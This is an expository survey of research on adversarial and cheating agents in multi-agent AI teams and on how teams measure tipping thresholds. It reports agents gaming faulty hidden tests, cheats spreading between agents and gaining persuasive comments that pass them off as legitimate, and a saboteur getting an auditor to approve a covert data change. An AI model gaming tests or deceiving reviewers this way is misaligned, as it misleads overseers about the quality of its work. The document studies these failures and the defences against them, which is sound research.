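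Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before the team accepts it. Ilin and Richtárik (2026) prove in *Local Work, Global Progress* that a shared solution never gets worse if a coordinator checks every change against the overall goal before merging it, though they tested this only with honest agents.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

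Vaid also built networks, each with one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 ordinary agents. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% at that point.

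Most of the agents that cheated at first had not seen another agent cheat. The initial cheating rate was 11%, but the planted cheater's six neighbours made up at most 3% of the ordinary agents. Agents that had not seen cheating may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

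After that, cheating spread between neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. If these rates applied in every round and neighbours were a random sample of the network, cheating would rise from 11% to 20%, 28% and then 34%, which matches the 34% in networks with random links. This match is only a consistency check, because the 44% and 2% rates come from the same experiment. In networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, cheating reached 26%, perhaps because cheaters there were seen by many of the same agents, but Vaid had too few networks to be confident of this difference.

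On a second programming problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Cheating can therefore spread rapidly on one task and not at all on another, even with the same model and the same kind of network.

### How honest work dilutes a cheat

These experiments were close to a worst case because no correct program could pass the faulty test, so the record never showed honest work being accepted. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied solvable tasks, where honest work could pass. They trained small models to produce code that fooled the tests, then gave other models examples of that code from different tasks.

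In a chain of agents, each one learns from k passing submissions by the agent before it. If only a small share x of these are cheats, the chance that an agent sees one is about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then cheats, and u the probability that it passes the tests when it has seen no cheats. Cheats then make up a share of about kxθ/u of the next set of passing submissions, so each step multiplies their share by

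R = kθ/u.

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a single cheat, R is 0.63 if agents pass 80% of tasks honestly, and 1.67 if they pass 30%. At the same copying rate, cheating therefore dies out on easy tasks and spreads on hard ones. Hu and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats along the chain. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and it grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

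In those growing chains, the copied code also gained more comments presenting the cheat as legitimate, and the comments became more persuasive. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* reports a similar effect of documentation in a small experiment on a simulated research team. Over eleven runs with gpt-5.1-codex-mini, an auditor objected to a saboteur's undocumented change to the data but approved it once the saboteur described it as part of the method.

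The chance of copying varied greatly between models. With five examples from one of the trained cheaters, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%, Claude Opus 5 in 16% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied cheats and the one Claude model did not. The studies used different model versions and cheats, so neither shows that one company's models are generally resistant. GPT-5.5 was also less resistant when it could retry after a failed test, cheating in 15% to 25% of the cases it had initially failed.

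### Errors that pass from message to message

An agent can also pass on a false statement without breaking any rule. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this with the probability sᵢ that agent i relies on a particular error:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)] × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

Here β is the chance that reading one affected colleague makes an agent adopt the error, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops it in a given round. The product runs over all the colleagues that agent i reads. While the error is still rare, it grows if

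βρ > δ,

where ρ measures how well connected the network is. If every agent reads the same number of colleagues, ρ equals that number.

Xie and colleagues estimated an adoption rate β of 0.37 and a correction rate δ of 0.025 for teams in which all agents talk to one another. If each agent reads four others, βρ is 1.48, about 60 times the correction rate. Reducing adoption alone would stop the error from growing only if β fell below 0.006. For teams organised around a central agent, they estimated a correction rate of zero.

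These estimates come from an error that agents had little reason to question. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions, then ran the team in six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even where the team included a reviewer. When they sent false claims as ordinary messages with no supporting language, these rarely reached the final product. The low correction rates may therefore not apply to errors that agents can recognise or have reason to check.

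Errors also spread further when they started with a central agent. In two frameworks with such an agent, an error planted there reached the whole team, while one planted with an outer agent reached 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. Xie and colleagues also argue that late correction is harder. When they intervened at the second step, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of affected work, compared with 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. This count has to rise with delay, so it shows how much work needs redoing, but not whether a late correction is more likely to fail.

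To fix this, the researchers added software that splits every message into single claims and checks each against claims already confirmed. It blocks contradictory claims and returns them to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the settings, it marks uncertain claims or checks them against outside sources. This kept the error out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (units of text) for each usable, error-free result, compared with 13,000 for self-review. The checks also relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built, which a real team may not have.

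Without blocking, the software still screened every claim but kept the error out in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no defence. Vaid's AI reviewer had a similar weakness, because the cheats it rejected stayed in the record for other agents to read. Removing them might have worked better, but Vaid did not test this.

A team may also need to know which of its members pass errors on. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same task with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. If three agents in a row pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of a change, for example, 36% of it reaches the final answer, and the second agent reduces it the most. The full method tracks several kinds of error at once, because one kind can turn into another. Across three Qwen models and six team structures, its predictions of how strongly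 errors would affect the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements (1 is a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction.

Yu and colleagues used the same approach to find agents whose work had worsened more than their faulty input could explain. Giving these agents relevant documents raised the team's accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with using no documents, and took 16% more tokens.

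### Cooperative seed agents

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, had two teams of language models choose between cooperating and defecting for ten rounds. Each team gains three points if both cooperate and loses three if both defect. If only one defects, it gains six and the other loses six. Some rounds count for several times as much. Before each choice, the members of each team argue in turn and then take a majority vote.

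Hsing and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model. In a team with four ordinary copies, one of these seed agents raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. Unlike the committed agents that overturn a naming convention, it gave reasons for its position. Hsing and colleagues put the tipping point at 40% seed agents in teams of five and 20% in teams of ten or more, though their results for the larger teams suggest an even lower share. The ranges below cover two versions of the game, with five runs of each.

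| Seed agents | Team of 5 | Team of 10 | Team of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32–38% | 40–42% | 52–60% |
| 1 | 36–80% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| 2 | 72–88% | 100% | 100% |

In the larger teams of ten and fifteen agents, a single seed agent (10% and 7% of the team) was enough. It had only one vote, so it must have influenced the others. The larger teams also cooperated more without a seed agent, which may explain part of the difference between team sizes.

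Hsing and colleagues tested whether arguments were responsible by limiting the seed agents to announcing their votes. With one seed agent in five, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. With four, it fell from 98% to 50%. Four cooperative votes out of five always win, so the restricted seed agents must often have voted to defect. The test therefore combines the loss of persuasion with a change in how the seed agents voted.

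Some of the cooperation lasted after the seed agents left. When the researchers replaced three of them with ordinary agents, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the level in teams that had never had a seed agent. The remaining agents could see the outcomes of earlier rounds, so their continued cooperation may reflect those outcomes as much as any lasting change in the agents.

The approach worked less well when agents met in pairs. In a simulated economy of 100 agents, the success rate of trades between ordinary agents over the whole run improved only when half the population were seed agents, and only from 34.8% to 38.2%. Late in the simulation the gain was larger, from 17.9% to 55.3%. In a broadcast discussion, every teammate hears the seed agent's argument in the same round, but in pairs, many ordinary agents had bad experiences with each other before they met enough seed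 agents.

The same method of persuasion can also spread uncooperative behaviour through a team. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent to argue for defection and placed it among Llama 3.1 8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

### Suspicion and correct dissent

Making agents more suspicious of one another may reduce the risk that errors spread, but it may also raise the risk that an agent rejects a teammate that is right. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes separate tests of these two risks.

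In the first, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent received no warning that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As the rate of lying increased, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

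In the second, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and these facts together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%.

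Making agents more suspicious helps them reject false claims but can also make them reject true ones. If agents accept a claim only when two colleagues report it independently, a single liar can't mislead them, but a member who alone knows a decisive fact can't convince them either. A trimming filter has the same drawback because it discards extreme values whether they come from a saboteur or an expert.

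Other experiments show more directly that suspicion can do harm. Hu and colleagues found that separate checking agents blocked most cheats, but even the checkers that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes an informal saboteur hunt in which a DeepSeek model "went entirely paranoid".

Anthropic argues that agents therefore need to base their trust on the source and the evidence, rather than become more or less suspicious in general. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which fits this view. But neither test varied how suspicious the agents were, and groups can also fail the second test because a member never mentions what it knows or gives up too soon. So the size of the trade-off for any given model is unknown.

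Whether a lone dissenter can correct a team's error probably depends on whether the other members can check what it tells them. In Vaid's experiments, when a lone agent warned its team about a faulty test, its teammates could read the problem and confirm that the test's expected answer was wrong. When only one member knows a fact, the others can't check it and have to decide how far to trust that member.

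## How dissent and sabotage affect a team's search for solutions

A dissenter can help a team even when its own answer is wrong, because it looks at options the others have passed over. This matters most when nobody knows the best answer at the start and the team has to search for it.

Suppose five agents face 20 options. One pays 10 points a round to each agent that chooses it, another pays 5, and the rest pay nothing. In the first round, each agent tries a different option, and one of them finds the option that pays 5. If all five adopt it, they earn 25 points a round and never learn that a better option exists. If one agent instead tries the other 15 options one by one, it finds the best one after eight rounds on average, and all five can then switch to it. Over the 100 rounds after the first, the team earns about 4,770 points instead of 2,500.

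### Measuring exploration

The simplest measures of exploration are the number of distinct options a team tries and the time until some member finds the best one. Another is the overlap between members' searches. If one agent checks files 1, 2 and 3 and another checks files 3, 4 and 5, they share one of the five files, an overlap of 20%.

A team can score well on these measures and still search badly, because an agent's reason for straying from the others affects what it finds. Random variation makes an agent pick an option arbitrarily. A sincere dissenter picks a different option because it has different information or priorities. An adversary sends its teammates to options it knows are poor. All three can increase the number of options the team tries, but trying the adversary's options wastes time.

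### Agents that discuss but decide separately

*The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025) compares two ways for a team of language models to act after a discussion. Under explicit consensus, the agents vote and all carry out the winning action. Under implicit consensus, each agent reads the discussion and then chooses its own action.

Wu and Ito measure disagreement by each agent's deviation dᵢ, the distance between its action and the team's most common or average action. An earlier version of the paper states the condition for disagreement to help as

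performance ≈ f(Σᵢ dᵢ),

where f has a single peak at a moderate total deviation. Wu and Ito put this forward as a hypothesis and did not derive it. The published version uses the average deviation instead, which makes teams of different sizes easier to compare.

They tested it in three scenarios. In the first, agents steered drones on a 10 × 10 grid towards up to three disasters, which moved and changed in severity. In the second, an adversary planted false claims in a 50-member network, and agents chose which members to fact-check. In the third, agents paid into a fund that benefited everyone only if the total reached a changing target. Most teams included agents with different priorities, such as saving lives or protecting power lines.

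| Scenario | Measure | Explicit consensus | Implicit consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster response | disasters covered | 68% | 95% |
| False claims | network misinformed at the end | 46% | 29% |
| Shared fund | rounds in which the team met the target | 77% | 89% |

Much of this gap comes from the experiment's rules, under which explicit consensus sends every drone to the same cell even when several disasters need attention. A team could also agree to send each drone to a different disaster, but Wu and Ito did not test this. The gap was smallest in the shared fund, where identical actions do less harm because only the total counts. It was also smaller with stronger models. In teams of 30 drones, coverage rose from 58% under explicit consensus to 94% under implicit consensus with Llama 2, and from 81% to 98% with DeepSeek-V3.

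Among teams using implicit consensus, those with varied roles covered 96% of disasters when the disasters changed often, while those with identical roles covered 87%. When disasters rarely changed, teams with identical roles did slightly better, at 94% against 93%. Sincere dissent between agents with different priorities therefore seems to help mainly when the best action keeps changing.

Coverage was highest when the drones' average deviation was between 2 and 3.5 grid steps. This range probably depends on the map. If two fires burn six steps apart and half the drones go to each, the average deviation is 3 and both fires are covered. If the fires were twelve steps apart, the best average would be 6. The average also doesn't determine the share of dissenters, since one drone in six straying 18 steps also produces an average of 3.

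In the false-claims scenario, an adversary planted claims that spread through a network. When it planted them rarely and they spread slowly, 35% of the network ended up misinformed under explicit consensus and 30% under implicit consensus. When it planted them almost every round and they spread three times as readily, the figures were 55% and 28%. Agents that chose separately could respond to several outbreaks at once. The adversary was outside the team, and Wu and Ito leave hostile team members to future work.

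### When random moves help

Wu and Ito also built a simple model to see whether random variation alone would help. Each agent's position changes according to

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)xᵢ(t) + αμ(t) + γ[a*(t) − xᵢ(t)] + βεᵢ(t),

where μ is the team's average position, a* is the best position, which sometimes jumps, and εᵢ is random noise. The numbers α, γ and β set the strength of the pull towards the team, the pull towards the best position, and the noise. More noise usually made performance worse. Wu and Ito mention a narrow range of settings in which a little noise helped, but this equation rules that out on average. The noise adds an error with a mean of zero to the position an agent would otherwise have had, which cannot reduce its average distance from the target. Any improvement was probably a chance difference between runs.

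Noise can help when a team gets stuck. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) studied a game in which 20 players in a network each choose one of three colours. They win when no two neighbours have the same colour, and earn more for finishing sooner. Each player sees only its own neighbours. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Neither can improve its own position, because any other colour creates a new conflict. The team can make progress only if someone makes a move that does not help immediately but shifts the conflict to a place where another player may be able to resolve it.

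The experiment involved 4,000 people in 230 games, each lasting up to five minutes. In most games, simple programs, or bots, replaced three players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot picked the colour that minimised its conflicts, but in some games it picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones.

Of these nine combinations, only bots with 10% noise in the most connected positions made a statistically significant difference. They cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103, and groups solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 without bots. In the same positions, bots with no noise reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots with 30% noise shortened the unresolvable conflicts but created more conflicts overall. The 10% bots reduced both the number of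 conflicts and the length of unresolvable ones, partly by making central players more willing to experiment and players at the edge steadier.

The benefit was greatest in networks with few possible solutions. It was about as large as the benefit from fixing three players' colours in advance to match a known solution. But each combination had only 20 games, and the p-value for the successful one was 0.015. If bots made no difference, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time. A test of all the groups together (p = 0.024) supports a real difference among them, but it is less certain which combination works best.

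Noise may help other groups too. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) extends the idea to artificial agents. In a commentary on the original experiment, the economist Gächter suggests testing which noise level and position work in other networks.

### Bad recommendations in a shared search

Deliberate misdirection is easiest to analyse in a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among K options whose average payoffs it does not know. Its lost reward, which researchers call regret, is

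R = Σₜ (μ* − μₜ),

where μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μₜ that of the option it chose in round t. To recognise that an option is worse by Δ, an agent needs about log T/Δ² tries over T rounds. Each try costs Δ, so each bad option costs about log T/Δ in total, and an agent working alone loses about K log T/Δ.

A team of n honest agents can divide K options among themselves, so that each agent explores K/n of them and occasionally asks a random teammate for the best option it has found. The best option spreads through the team, and each agent's long-run loss falls to about (K/n) log T/Δ. With 100 options and 25 agents, each agent has to explore only four options itself.

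Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that one malicious agent can cancel the gain from collaborating just by recommending options at random, however many honest agents there are. The honest agents try whatever is recommended, so each ends up exploring every bad option, as it would have done alone, and the team earns less reward.

The remedy is a blocking rule. The agents work in phases, and each receives one recommendation at the end of a phase. If the recommended option does not become the agent's most-used option in the next phase, j, the agent ignores the recommender until phase j^η, where η is greater than 1. With η = 2, an agent that blocks a teammate in phase 10 listens to it again in phase 100. If that teammate's next recommendation is also bad, the block lasts until about phase 10,000. Early blocks are short because honest agents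 also make mistakes before they have enough data. Later blocks are long enough to limit how much of its teammates' time each malicious agent can waste.

With m malicious agents, the long-run loss is then at most proportional to (m + K/n) log T/Δ. The table shows the exact guarantee for 100 options and 25 honest agents, with η = 2 and all the worse options equally bad. It leaves out a fixed loss from the early rounds, before the best option has spread.

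| Malicious agents | f | Maximum long-run loss, relative to the guarantee for an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 72% |
| 29 | 0.54 | 99% |

This guarantee means that honest agents still benefit from sharing when malicious agents are a slight majority. The team can tolerate so many because an honest agent can test any recommendation by trying it, and doesn't have to agree with any other agent. The guarantee also covers adversaries that build credibility with good advice and abuse it later. In simulations with ten malicious agents, the blocking rule cut the honest agents' loss by more than half compared with the same method without blocking.

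### When honest agents block each other

These results assume that any agent can consult any other. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, showed that the same rule can fail badly when links are missing. They placed the honest agents in a line and linked all of them to one malicious agent. The malicious agent's recommendations can make neighbours along the line block each other repeatedly, so word of the best option spreads very slowly. The time it takes to reach the far end grows at least as fast as e^(e^(n/3)), which for 12 agents is more than 10²³ rounds.

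In random networks where about half of all pairs of agents were linked, agents using the blocking rule could also lose more than agents that blocked nobody. Where a quarter of pairs were linked, they could lose more than agents working alone.

Under the revised rule, an agent blocks a teammate for a poor recommendation only if its own estimate of the best option has not changed recently, because an agent whose estimate is still changing cannot reliably judge recommendations. With this rule, an agent's long-run loss depends only on how many of its neighbours are malicious, not on the number of malicious agents elsewhere in the network.

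In other methods, agents share the payoffs they have observed and trim the extreme values. The method in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that no honest agent does worse than it would alone with a standard method, and that the honest agents do better in total. This requires each honest agent to have at least 3B + 1 neighbours, of which at most B are Byzantine.

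*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents a method that works when any share α of an agent's neighbours below one half is Byzantine, if the agents know α in advance. The upper bound on lost reward grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25 when α is 10%, 2 at 25% and 10 at 45%. The method can exceed the one-third bound because all honest reports are estimates of the same payoffs, so an honest majority is enough to keep the agent's estimate close to the truth.

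### Faulty robots in swarms

Robots that search for objects often rely on directions from one another. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* describes simulations of 25 robots that carried items between two sites. One saboteur, 4% of the team (f = 0.04), knew the right path but gave directions that were off by 90 degrees. The other 24 robots collected half as many items as they did without a saboteur, because the false directions kept breaking the chain they normally formed along the path. Like the bandit agents without a blocking rule, these robots accepted all the information they received.

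A stubborn robot disrupts averaging just as other committed agents do. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, where robots estimate how common something is in their surroundings, a single robot that always reports zero keeps the swarm from agreeing on the true figure of 75%. It concludes that such a robot also prevents agreement under trimming, but only because the paper counts the stubborn robot among those that must agree. The paper holds its blockchain method to an easier standard, which requires only a shared estimate that has stopped changing.

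Robots that merely malfunction may do no harm. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* reports tests in which up to five robots developed various faults while the swarm moved towards a light. In some cases the faulty swarm performed much better than the normal one. The effect depends on the fault and the task, so the number of faulty robots is not enough to predict how well a swarm will do.

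### A search for software flaws without adversaries

Anthropic gave 45 language-model agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code.

With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, but the independent agents were limited to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient within the core code.

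The team and the independent agents found only 12 of the same flaws, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. If it missed the same proportion of all the flaws in the core code, where it found about 133, the total there would be around 230. The true number is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the easiest flaws. With Claude Opus 4.8, the team found 41 flaws and the independent agents found 14, with 3 in common, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*. Running both kinds of search therefore finds flaws that either alone would miss.

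The coordinated agents specialised in different kinds of flaw, so they didn't all do the same work. Agents running the same model don't always make different choices like this. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a shared project. When agents in a group were each free to build anything impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

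None of the agents in the flaw search was adversarial. A saboteur could falsely report that it had checked a section of code and found nothing, which might keep other agents from checking that section. The final review would not catch this, because it covered only the flaws that agents submitted. One way to detect the false report would be to have some agents check the same code independently.

### Whether there is a best share of dissenters

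None of these studies finds a best share of dissenters for search. Wu and Ito measured how far actions differed, not how many agents dissented. Shirado and Christakis always used three bots among 20 players (15%) and leave the effect of changing that share to future work. The 10% in their study is how often the bots moved at random while otherwise pursuing the shared goal. That figure applies to a game in which players get stuck and can see at once whether a move has created a conflict. With malicious recommenders, the guarantee gets steadily worse as more are added, so the best number of them is zero.

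Probably no single share of dissenters is best, even when they are sincere, because the value of searching depends on how much time is left. In the example with 20 options, the five agents have found the option worth 5 and have 15 options left to try. With 100 rounds left, the team does best if all five keep searching, since they need at most three rounds to find the best option, but with one round left it does best if none of them search.

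## How thresholds are measured

To measure a team's threshold, experimenters choose an outcome and a type of adversary, run the team many times with different proportions of adversaries, and estimate the proportion at which the outcome changes. They need many runs because the same team with the same number of adversaries may succeed in one run and fail in the next. They may also repeat the test with larger or smaller teams. The estimate depends on the choices made at each step.

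### Fixing the outcome and the adversary

Studies of tipping measure different events. Passaro and colleagues looked for the share of committed agents at which half of the runs flip. De Marzo and colleagues looked for the ratio at which the average opinion crosses an even split. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of 100 to 2,000 trading agents, some of which spread false information to push up a price and then sell. They counted the market as collapsed if, on any of 30 days, the false information had spread widely and either the price or the ease of trading had passed a set limit.

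Magistrali and Shani measured two outcomes, and one can rise while the other falls. Their twelve agents decided whether to dismiss a security alert, and the committed agents always dismissed it. The first outcome, the honest agents' average probability of dismissing the alert, rose from 61% with two committed agents to 66% with four and 68% with five. The second, "capture", required at least 75% of the honest agents to favour dismissal for three rounds in a row. With four committed agents, this means six of the eight honest agents, but with five it means six of seven, or 86%. If honest agents decided independently at the measured rates, the chance of reaching the 75% threshold in a given round would fall from 45% to 30% when the fifth committed agent joined.

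The adversary needs an equally exact description. Wiesmeier and colleagues gave the misleading adviser in their engineering team several different instructions. It misled the leader most often when it claimed that its false formula was valid in this special case. When it chose its own tactics, it prevented a decision in about 67% of trials. Which of these two advisers is more dangerous therefore depends on whether the experiment measures how often the leader is misled or how often the team fails to decide.

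### Adding adversaries or replacing honest members

Berdoz and colleagues added adversaries to eight honest agents, and Anand and Pappas added them to fifteen. Magistrali and Shani instead replaced members of a team of twelve with adversaries. Adding four adversaries to eight honest agents produces the same team as replacing four members of twelve, with f = 0.33, but the first design compares that team with eight honest agents and the second compares it with twelve.

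In the yes-or-no voting example, where each honest agent is right 80% of the time, a team of five honest agents and two adversaries is right 74% of the time. Without adversaries, five honest agents are right 94% of the time and seven are right 97%. The adversaries therefore lower accuracy by 20 percentage points if they join a team of five, and by 23 if they replace two members of a team of seven.

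The difference between adding adversaries and replacing members is larger when team size itself affects agreement, as in the number game, where larger honest teams agreed less often. An experimenter who adds adversaries therefore also needs results from all-honest teams of the enlarged size. An experimenter who replaces members needs results from smaller all-honest teams, to separate the effect of losing good members from the harm done by bad ones. Adding adversaries represents outsiders joining a team, while replacing members represents an attacker taking over existing ones.

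The designs also raise the share of adversaries by different amounts. Adding one to four adversaries to eight honest agents gives shares of 11%, 20%, 27% and 33%, so each addition raises the share by less than the one before. In a team of twelve, each honest agent replaced by an adversary raises the share by 8.3 points.

### How many runs are enough

If a team fails in a share p of n runs, its true failure rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

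[p + c²/(2n) ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/(4n²))] / (1 + c²/n),

where c = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, p ± c√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down at the extremes. For a team that never fails in 25 runs, it gives a range of exactly 0% to 0%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 25 | 48% | 30–67% |
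| 96 of 200 | 48% | 41–55% |
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 0–13% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |

Berdoz and colleagues ran 25 games per setting. That is too few to tell whether a team that succeeded in 12 of them is above or below a 50% threshold. Even if none of the 25 games ended in a corrupted decision, the true rate of corruption could still be one game in eight. Each perfect score that Anand and Pappas's trimming filter achieved in a set of ten games is compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

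Small samples can also produce patterns by chance. With two adversaries and no filter, Anand and Pappas's teams agreed in four of ten games that lasted 10 rounds, seven of ten that lasted 20 and two of ten that lasted 30. Even the gap between seven and two is weak evidence that the number of rounds matters, because a gap at least that large would appear in about 7% of such comparisons if the number of rounds had no effect. Anand and Pappas attribute the fluctuations to the small number of games.

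Wiesmeier and colleagues chose their number of trials by running one setting 100 times and checking when the mix of outcomes stopped changing much. From the 26th trial on, it stayed within five percentage points of the final mix, so they used 30 trials per setting. But a running average can stabilize long before it is precise. In their main setting, the adviser misled the leader in 13 of 30 trials (43%), and their confidence interval was 20–70%. The Wilson interval for the same data is 27–61%.

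All these intervals assume that runs are independent. If 200 runs consist of ten questions asked 20 times each, and some questions are much easier than others, runs on the same question are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 runs give about as much information as 42 independent runs. Agents in the same run influence each other, so ten agents in one run do not count as ten independent observations either.

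### Searching for the crossing

In an even sweep, the experimenter tests evenly spaced shares of adversaries and finds the two neighbouring shares between which the failure rate passes 50%. Anand and Pappas increased the number of adversaries in steps and ran 30 games at each step. Zhang and colleagues tested shares concentrated near the expected threshold, then drew a straight line between the two results on either side of 50% to estimate where the failure rate reaches 50%. For example, if 40% of runs fail with 4% adversaries and 60% fail with 5%, the estimated threshold is 4.5%.

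Zhang and colleagues used early trial runs to choose some of the shares of harmful agents to test, then left those runs out of the results. They fixed all the shares before calculating the final thresholds, so they could not keep adding shares until they got a convenient answer. When no tested share reached 50%, they reported no threshold. In a scenario where agents traded with themselves to fake activity, the market never collapsed with up to 12% harmful agents, which shows only that any threshold is above 12%.

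Bisection needs fewer runs than an even sweep. The experimenter starts with a range that contains the threshold and tests the middle. If more than half of the runs flip, the threshold must be in the lower half of the range; otherwise, it must be in the upper half. Seven steps narrow a range of 0–100% to less than one percentage point. With 200 runs at each step, as in Passaro and colleagues' network study, that takes 1,400 runs. An even sweep that tests every whole percentage from 0 to 100, also with 200 runs each, would take 20,200.

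One wrong step in bisection excludes the threshold from the rest of the search. If each run has a 40% chance of flipping at the tested share, a majority of 25 runs will flip about 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for 200 runs. Bisection also assumes that more committed agents always make a flip more likely, and it gives one point rather than the shape of the curve.

The resolution of the search matters when thresholds are very low. Passaro and colleagues searched to within 0.01 of the population, which is 100 agents in a population of 10,000. For six word pairs, 1 to 32 committed agents were enough to overturn the word that Llama populations favoured less. The search could not reliably rank network positions whose thresholds differed by so few agents.

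A forward-and-backward sweep tests whether the threshold depends on the population's history. De Marzo and colleagues started with 30 committed agents promoting B alongside 50 ordinary agents. They gradually removed the committed agents, added up to 30 promoting A, and then reversed the process. Each step began with the opinions left by the previous one. If the population switches to A at one point in the forward sweep and back to B at a different point in the reverse sweep, its opinion between those points depends on its history.

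A sweep that moves too fast can produce the same gap in a population with no lasting memory. De Marzo and colleagues allowed 50 updates after each change before measuring, and each update involved one randomly chosen agent. On average, 18 of the 50 agents would not have updated in that time, so delay could account for part of the gap. Repeating the sweep more slowly would test this, because a gap caused by delay should shrink. Delay probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since in their other experiments some populations kept their new opinion after the committed agents had left.

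Magistrali and Shani tested more directly whether past pressure from committed agents still affects a population after those agents are removed. They replaced six committed agents with honest ones after either 5 or 30 rounds of pressure, using eight populations for each duration. In their main scenario, average behaviour returned close to its original level in both cases, so the longer exposure had no clear lasting effect.

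### Telling a threshold from a gradual decline

Every falling success rate that starts above 50% and ends below it has a crossing, but not every crossing is a tipping point. Fitting an S-shaped curve to all the results shows how abrupt the change is. A common choice is

P(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f − f₅₀)/s)),

where P is the failure rate, f₅₀ is the share at which half of the runs fail, and s sets how gradual the change is. The failure rate rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 4.4s. The two curves below have the same midpoint, but one makes that rise over 10 points of adversarial share and the other over 50.

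| Adversarial share | Failure rate, steep curve | Failure rate, gradual curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 39% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 61% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 79% |

The runs also locate the midpoint more precisely when the curve is steep. With 25 runs, the failure rate near the midpoint is uncertain by about 18 points either way. On the steep curve, the failure rate rises by 11 points for each point of adversarial share, so the threshold is uncertain by less than two points. On the gradual curve, it rises by only 2.2 points, so the threshold is uncertain by about eight. With 200 runs, the uncertainty in the threshold falls to 0.6 points on the steep curve and 3 on the gradual one. Reporting a threshold to the nearest percentage point is therefore meaningful only if the change is steep.

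The formula above assumes that the team never fails without adversaries and always fails with enough of them. Many language-model teams fail often even when every member is honest. For these teams, the 50% crossing may reflect the model's own failures more than the adversaries' effect, and the curve needs a separate parameter for the failure rate without adversaries. A fitting program will also report a midpoint outside the range of adversary shares tested, but that midpoint is only an extrapolation.

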